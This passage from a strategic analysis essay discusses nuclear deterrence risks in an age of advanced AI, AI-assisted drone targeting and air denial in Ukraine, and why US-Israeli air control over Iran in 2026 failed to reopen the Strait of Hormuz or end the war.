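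Spreading missiles out and building decoys would make a first strike harder. But driving missile trucks faster would cause more accidents, and local commanders given authority to launch could make mistakes that a president would have caught. Reducing radio traffic would make the trucks harder to find, but would also make it harder to send an order to stop.

Another response is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, so that the silos are empty when the warheads arrive. Leaders might have very little time to check the report. Pimpale says submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

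Shorter deadlines also make it tempting to let software decide. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not let AI make key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Those statements still allow AI to interpret the warning data, and a leader with five minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept its interpretation.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states that fear losing their deterrent to adopt riskier strategies. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, reports the view that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose their weapons. A massive first strike on the United States would usually be suicidal, because American submarines would survive to retaliate. A leader might still launch one after concluding that an American attack was certain,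 or might fire one or two weapons to try to frighten Washington into stopping.

Attacking the AI program itself would be less desperate. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centers and chip factories, expecting the war to stay limited because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The rival would have to strike before the new system was ready, while knowing least about whether the system would work.

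## Control of the air in Ukraine and Iran, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power with the help of AI, but two current wars provide evidence about controlling a domain. AI has helped armies find targets in both. Neither side controls the air in Ukraine. The United States and Israel gained control of the air over Iran within days of attacking in February 2026, but more than nine months later they had not ended the war on their own terms.

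### How Ukraine kept Russian aircraft away

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with one of the largest and most advanced air forces in the world, but it never won air superiority. *In Denial About Denial* (Bremer and Grieco, 2022), by an American air force colonel and a defense scholar, argues that Ukraine had found an alternative to the Western pursuit of air superiority. Under this strategy, which they call air denial, a country keeps enough defenses working that the enemy's crewed aircraft can't use the sky freely, but does not try to control the sky.

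*Air denial* (Bremer and Grieco, 2022) describes two layers of Ukrainian air defenses. The outer layer consisted of truck-mounted and tracked missile launchers from the Cold War. Their crews fired, switched off their radars and drove away before Russian aircraft could find them. Pilots who flew low to avoid these missiles came within range of the inner layer, which included anti-aircraft guns and thousands of shoulder-fired missiles.

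Russian pilots stayed away as long as some of the launchers survived, so the launchers did not have to shoot down many aircraft. Bremer and Grieco call this an "air defense in being", which recalls Torrington's fleet in being. Mobile launchers are hard to destroy. In 1991 the American-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq and still could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. Russian pilots had a harder task, because the launchers they were hunting could shoot at them.

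Russia soon moved its own S-400 missile batteries close to the front, and Ukrainian pilots had to keep their distance too. By August 2022 neither side's crewed aircraft could operate regularly near the front line. Ukraine benefited more at first, because it was about to attack. Grieco and Bremer argued in *Success denied* (Defense News) that air denial was a precondition for Ukraine's counteroffensive that fall. Russia could not use its aircraft to find where Ukrainian troops were gathering or to respond quickly once they attacked.

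A simpler explanation is that the Russian air force was bad at complex operations. Bremer and Grieco agree that it was, but think a better air force would have had similar trouble near the ground. We can't tell from Ukraine alone, because only one air force has tried to take control of the air there. The later campaign over Iran suggests that both explanations are partly right. American and Israeli aircraft quickly took control of the air at high altitude, but cheap weapons flying close to the ground kept causing damage.

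### Drones close to the ground

In *Contesting the Air Littoral*, Grieco and Bremer use "air littoral" for the airspace between the ground and the altitudes where fighters and bombers usually fly. An air force that controlled the higher altitudes once controlled much of the air littoral too, because aircraft had to pass through those altitudes to reach it. Small drones don't, because they take off near the front and can stay low.

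An army with enough cheap drones can also keep some of them overhead all day by sending up replacements. Crewed aircraft are expensive and soon have to return for fuel. In Tunisia in November 1942, the Allies flew nearly twice as many sorties as the Germans, but their airfields were so far away that they could rarely spend more than ten minutes over the battlefield. German dive-bombers waited nearby until the Allied fighters left. An army can also accept losing drones more easily, because the operator survives, whereas training a new fighter pilot takes about ten years and costs $6 million to $10 million.

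Ukraine connects its drones through Delta, software that volunteers began developing in the mid-2010s. Delta combines drone video, intercepted radio traffic and satellite images on a shared map and assigns targets to drone crews. Commanders say it has cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from about 20 minutes to between three and five, according to *Секрет українських перемог*, РБК-Україна's summary of a *New York Times* report. A truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, but 2 kilometers in four. This faster targeting is much of what Cebrowski and Garstka hoped for from networks in 1998.

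AI picks out possible targets in drone video and steers some drones during the last part of their flight. The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, quotes a claim that Ukrainian software detects about 70 percent of enemy equipment, in about 2.2 seconds per target. Trench Art reports that AI steering, which works even when jamming cuts the link to the operator, spread to short-range drones in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026.

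The software still makes simple mistakes. Ukrainian drone crews told CEPA, an American research center, that it has trouble with trees and sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to check what it finds. CEPA's article also describes simpler drones, controlled through fiber-optic cables, as the dominant type.

### Attrition at the front

Together, these systems have made it very dangerous to move near the front. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the fighting, describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line. Neither army can gather large numbers of troops or vehicles there, and neither has been able to make rapid, deep advances since late 2023.

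Ukraine's recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, according to defense ministry figures (Averre, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, 2026), though a hit doesn't always destroy the target. In September, drones caused about 70 percent of the 46,230 Russian casualties that Ukraine counted, based on figures in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026).

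Crews from one branch of the Ukrainian forces flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November, hit 188,145 targets and killed or wounded 50,289 soldiers, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is about 43 hits for every 100 missions, and one casualty for roughly every nine missions. The branch put the average cost per casualty at $1,050.

All these numbers come from Ukraine. Crews upload video of each strike, and a government program checks it. Verified hits earn them points they can exchange for more equipment, so they have some reason to overcount. Changes in territory provide an independent check on the overall picture. Russia gained just under 20 square kilometers in November after small net losses in the two previous months, according to an AFP analysis of ISW data in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. Since May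 it has gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometers a month, compared with hundreds in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it would need almost 50 years to take another 1 percent of Ukraine.

Ukraine put Russian casualties in November 2026 at 68,104, its highest monthly figure of the war. ISW calculated that this came to about 3,424 Russians killed or seriously wounded for each square kilometer gained (Факти ICTV, *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року*, 2026). Russian troops made fewer attacks around Dobropillia, their main objective in the east, and failed to cut the road from there to Kramatorsk. A month earlier, ISW had judged that Russia had lost the initiative in much of the theater (Cole, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, 2026).

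The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American research group that advocates air power, predicted that in a war of attrition without air superiority, Russia would win because it had more people and equipment. But so far in 2026, Russia has lost about 455,000 soldiers killed and wounded while recruiting about 415,000, by a NATO estimate in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). Drones have made Russia's advantage in numbers matter less than the institute expected. Russia may still change the balance by calling up more men, which NATO officials think it is preparing to do.

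The institute's case for air superiority does not depend on that prediction. It wanted Ukraine to win control of the air at chosen times and places, using long-range missiles, drones, cyber operations and aircraft together, so that the Ukrainian army could advance again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia* (2025) likewise argued, in reply to Grieco and Bremer, that air superiority remains valuable however many cheap drones there are. The deadlock gives both sides some support. Air denial has helped Ukraine survive and stop Russian advances, but Russia still holds about 19 percent of the country.

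Air denial is also incomplete. Russian aircraft release glide bombs from beyond the range of most Ukrainian air defenses. The Institute for the Study of War judges that months of attacks on supply routes with drones and these bombs probably helped Russian troops advance toward Pokrovsk and, later, near Huliaipole. Russia has also stepped up its bombardment of Ukrainian cities.

### The opening attack on Iran

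On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said an attack "across all domains of warfare" had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The coalition struck about 150 in the first 24 hours of the 1991 war against Iraq, according to David Deptula, who helped plan that campaign. Both figures appear in Michael Schmitt's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Just Security, 2026).

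AI may have helped planners to work at this pace. The Pentagon developed Maven, an AI system, to pick out possible targets in data from many sensors. But the number of targets is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. American and Israeli planners had years to study Iran's air bases, radars and headquarters, and a large force with guided weapons could strike a long list of known sites without AI. Neda Bolourchi, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, includes faster AI-enabled targeting among the lessons of the war but does not estimate how many targets software found. Bolourchi is more concerned that commanders may choose targets faster than they can explain or check their choices.

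The contribution of cyber and space operations is just as hard to measure. Caine's phrase "all domains" includes them, and hacking a radar or jamming a radio link would have made the first bombing runs safer. But bombs were hitting the same air-defense network at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The same was true of the raid on Caracas eight weeks earlier.

American and Israeli aircraft could soon strike across much of Iran with little risk. Schmitt calls this air supremacy, but Bremer and Grieco, in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), describe air superiority over large parts of the south and west, mostly above 20,000 feet. By the official definition, supremacy means the enemy cannot interfere effectively, even with missiles. Iranian drones destroyed expensive radars and command facilities in the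 region and struck ports and airfields. Because of the danger, American carriers, stealth fighters and tankers moved back to the Arabian Sea, Jordan and Israel. The United States and Israel therefore had supremacy over much of Iran but not over the bases and sea lanes that the war depended on.

### Aims and results

Official American statements named several military aims. Political leaders also hinted at changing Iran's government, and later added the aim of reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

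| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy missile and drone forces | Heavy damage, but Iran continues to attack ships and neighboring countries |
| Destroy the navy | Much of the traditional fleet sunk, but mines and small craft remain |
| End the nuclear threat | Nobody has verified where much of the enriched uranium is |
| Weaken Iran's armed allies | The Houthis in Yemen have attacked Saudi oil and military sites |
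| Change the government | Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Most of the Gulf's oil gets out, but attacks on ships continue |

Killing Khamenei showed how precisely the attackers could strike, but they could not choose his successor. His son Mojtaba, who replaced him, is by most accounts at least as hardline. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organization, kept their authority and may have gained more.

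Bombing can't solve the problem of Iran's uranium. Aircraft can wreck a building, but someone has to go inside to find out what was in it and what the Iranians had already moved. President Trump said that American strikes in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, but the program was again one of the reasons for attacking in 2026. A reliable count of the uranium would need Iranian declarations and inspectors on the ground.

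### Closing the strait

Iran responded to the attack by declaring the strait closed. CNA's *US-Israel strikes on Iran put focus on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes a radio broadcast, apparently from the Iranian navy, telling ships that transit was forbidden. Within a day, ship crossings had fallen 81 percent from their level six days earlier. Four crude oil tankers crossed on March 1, compared with an average of 24 a day in January. Traffic fell this much before Iran could have hit more than a few ships.

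Some Gulf exporters depended on the strait more than others. The Maritime Executive's *The Continuously Shifting Control of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) compares exports in February and March. Exports fell by about 40 percent for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have pipelines to ports outside the strait, and by about 80 percent for Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar. Iran, which was blocking its neighbors' trade, kept exporting about 2 million barrels a day, so at first it was doing better than they were.

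The United States responded in the spring by blockading Iran's ports. On June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum for a 60-day ceasefire and a framework for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The agreement collapsed in July after new clashes, and Trump restored the blockade on July 14. By August 14 traffic through the strait had nearly stopped again. Washington said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely, and an Iranian official said the talks were making no progress, according to Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*.

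Shipowners then found ways around the danger. Gulf News' *Is Iran losing its grip on the Strait of Hormuz?* reports, citing the ship-tracking firm Kpler, that by late August more than 80 percent of oil and gas cargoes were either taking a route close to Oman or sailing with their transponders, which broadcast a ship's identity and position, turned off. Almost nobody had used the Omani route a month earlier. Tankers now cross at night in a lane that American forces protect, transfer their oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman and go back for more. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* reports that about two-thirds of the region's crude leaves this way and the rest by pipeline.

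Whether the strait is open depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Compared with before the war |
|---|---|
| Crossings by ships with transponders on, early December | 6% |
| All ship traffic, mid-November | about 35% |
| Exports of refined fuel by all routes, November | about 67% |
| Exports of crude and condensate by all routes, November | 88% |

The first figure comes from EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) and the second from Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*. Ghaddar and Adomaitis, in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*, give the export figures, which leave out Iran's own oil. (Condensate is a light oil that comes up with natural gas.)

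These numbers are compatible because a few large tankers can carry so much oil. November's crude exports were about 13 million barrels a day. Two-thirds of that is about 8.7 million, roughly half of what passed through the strait in 2025. Four or five supertankers could carry that much each day, whereas about 138 ships of all kinds crossed daily before the war. Container ships and other vessels without cargo valuable enough to justify the risk have mostly stayed away.

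Iran has meanwhile attacked more ships. In November, the British navy's monitoring center received reports of 17 attacks, while Noam Raydan of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted at least 33 vessels hit, including at least 16 supertankers. Supertankers would have needed about 130 loaded trips to carry all the crude that went through the strait that month, so there was about one supertanker attack for every eight trips. This is only a rough guide to the risk, since some ships were smaller and Iran also attacks empty ones. Since February, the International Maritime Organization has confirmed at least 147 incidents in which ships were damaged, and 26 deaths.

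The war was still unsettled in early December. On December 4 Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States fully met seven conditions. Trump said he needed no deal because the blockade was enough, and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports all three statements). American aircraft were still bombing air-defense and cruise-missile sites along the strait that week, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On December 6, as diplomats met in Qatar, Iran reported hits on five more tankers (Nicastro, *Iran War Day 282*, 2026).

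### Why control of the air was not enough

Schmitt explains the result with Pape's finding that bombing coerces best by denial. To deny Iran its strategy, the United States would have had to make ships safe, but Iran could keep the danger believable without a large force. One attack on a supertanker every two days, about the rate in November, takes only a few crews with drones, mines or missiles. An air campaign that destroyed 90 percent of Iran's launchers might leave enough to keep the strait closed, somewhat as a few surviving weapons can be enough for nuclear deterrence.

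Schmitt also argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the campaign's best threat too early and convinced his successors that they were fighting for survival. A force ready to exploit the shock of the opening attack, such as troops able to seize the coast along the strait, might have gained an advantage, but no such operation followed. Iran then used the pauses between later rounds of strikes to recover.

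Bremer and Grieco put more weight on equipment. American forces could hit targets across Iran from distant bases, but a drone launched from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker in minutes. Stopping it takes aircraft and defenses that stay near the ships, and the United States had bought few of the cheap interceptors and long-endurance aircraft suited to that work. They conclude that more bombing of the same kind would not have helped. The protected lane off Oman, which opened after they wrote, supports their emphasis on staying close, although it has not stopped the attacks.

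Bolourchi argues that air superiority did not give the United States control of commercial shipping. Warships may be able to pass through a strait while merchant ships stay in port, because insurers, owners and crews decide for themselves whether a voyage is safe enough. The sudden collapse of traffic in March fits this explanation very well, but events since August fit it less well. In October, confirmed attacks reached their highest monthly total, yet crude exports had almost recovered. Owners accepted the danger because tanker rates were at record levels, and shippers found ways to expose fewer vessels to it. Iran's threat still raises costs and keeps many ships away, but it no longer stops most of the oil.

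Whether the campaign succeeded also depends on which of its changing aims is used to judge it. It achieved a good deal if the aim was to weaken Iran's navy and missile forces, but has so far failed if the aim was to replace the government. Reopening the strait is an odd measure of success, because the strait was open before the war. When a government adds aims as a war goes on, its air force may keep hitting targets without bringing the war closer to an end.

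### The case for air superiority and the blockade

By Deptula's standard, the Americans and Israelis had a great deal of freedom to attack Iran but much less freedom from attack, since Iran kept hitting bases, ports and ships. Deptula could argue that the war shows the harm done by incomplete control. This argument has some merit, but it makes the standard very hard to meet. If control requires stopping nearly every cheap drone and sea mine, even the world's strongest air force did not achieve it against a much weaker enemy.

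Control of the high sky has also helped American ships and aircraft protect a shipping lane and enforce a blockade close to Iran, because Iran's air force and most of its navy can't challenge them. By December 4 the blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels. The American military said in November that it had kept Iran from exporting more than $30 billion worth of crude. At March's rate of 2 million barrels a day and a price of $90 a barrel, Iran would have exported about $22 billion worth in the 120 days from July 14, so the military's estimate is plausible if it includes the earlier blockade in the spring.

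Iran also began the war with 136 million barrels of oil stored on tankers and elsewhere outside the region, and kept selling it to China. Kpler reports that this reserve has run out. Chinese buyers pay with a delay, so Iran's oil revenue may fall to zero by mid-December. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also expects the revenue to run out by the end of the year. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group thinks the steady flow of other countries' oil has weakened Iran's bargaining position, and that Iran is attacking more tankers to restore it.

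This is the strongest evidence that the United States may yet get more of what it wants. But intelligence assessments from the first blockade estimated that Iran could hold out for at least 90 to 120 days, and the second had lasted 145 days by December 6 without a concession on the strait. Smugglers have moved about $1 billion worth of oil past it. The war has also raised oil prices by about 30 percent and depleted US missile stocks, which may take three years or more to rebuild. A blockade hurts an enemy continuously, as Schmitt notes, whereas an air strike is a single event the enemy can try to absorb. Earlier blockades of great powers rarely forced a surrender by themselves, but Iran is weaker than those countries were and depends heavily on one export.

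### The limits of both wars as tests

In Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have used AI to do familiar jobs faster, and neither war has involved anything like the superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The United States has far better AI than Iran, but used it to support a bombing campaign and a blockade that would have been familiar to officers in the 1990s. A much more capable AI might find most of the mobile launchers along the strait, or design interceptors cheap enough to protect every tanker. It would have more trouble confirming what is inside a collapsed tunnel without sending anyone to look.

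In Ukraine, both armies have drones, sensors and some AI, and each copies what works for the other. The front therefore shows what dense sensing does when both sides have it. If Ukraine alone could see 20 kilometers past the front line, it could safely gather tanks for an attack while its drones struck Russian troops wherever they moved, but neither side has had that advantage for long.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war there provides little evidence about nuclear retaliation. Their absence also makes Iran an easier opponent than Russia or China, so the failure to impose terms so far is evidence against the claim that control of the air is enough by itself. This evidence is weaker than a full-scale war would provide, because the United States has not invaded Iran and has often paused its strikes. If Iran accepts American terms this winter after its oil money runs out, the blockade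 will deserve much of the credit, along with the control of the air that helps protect it.
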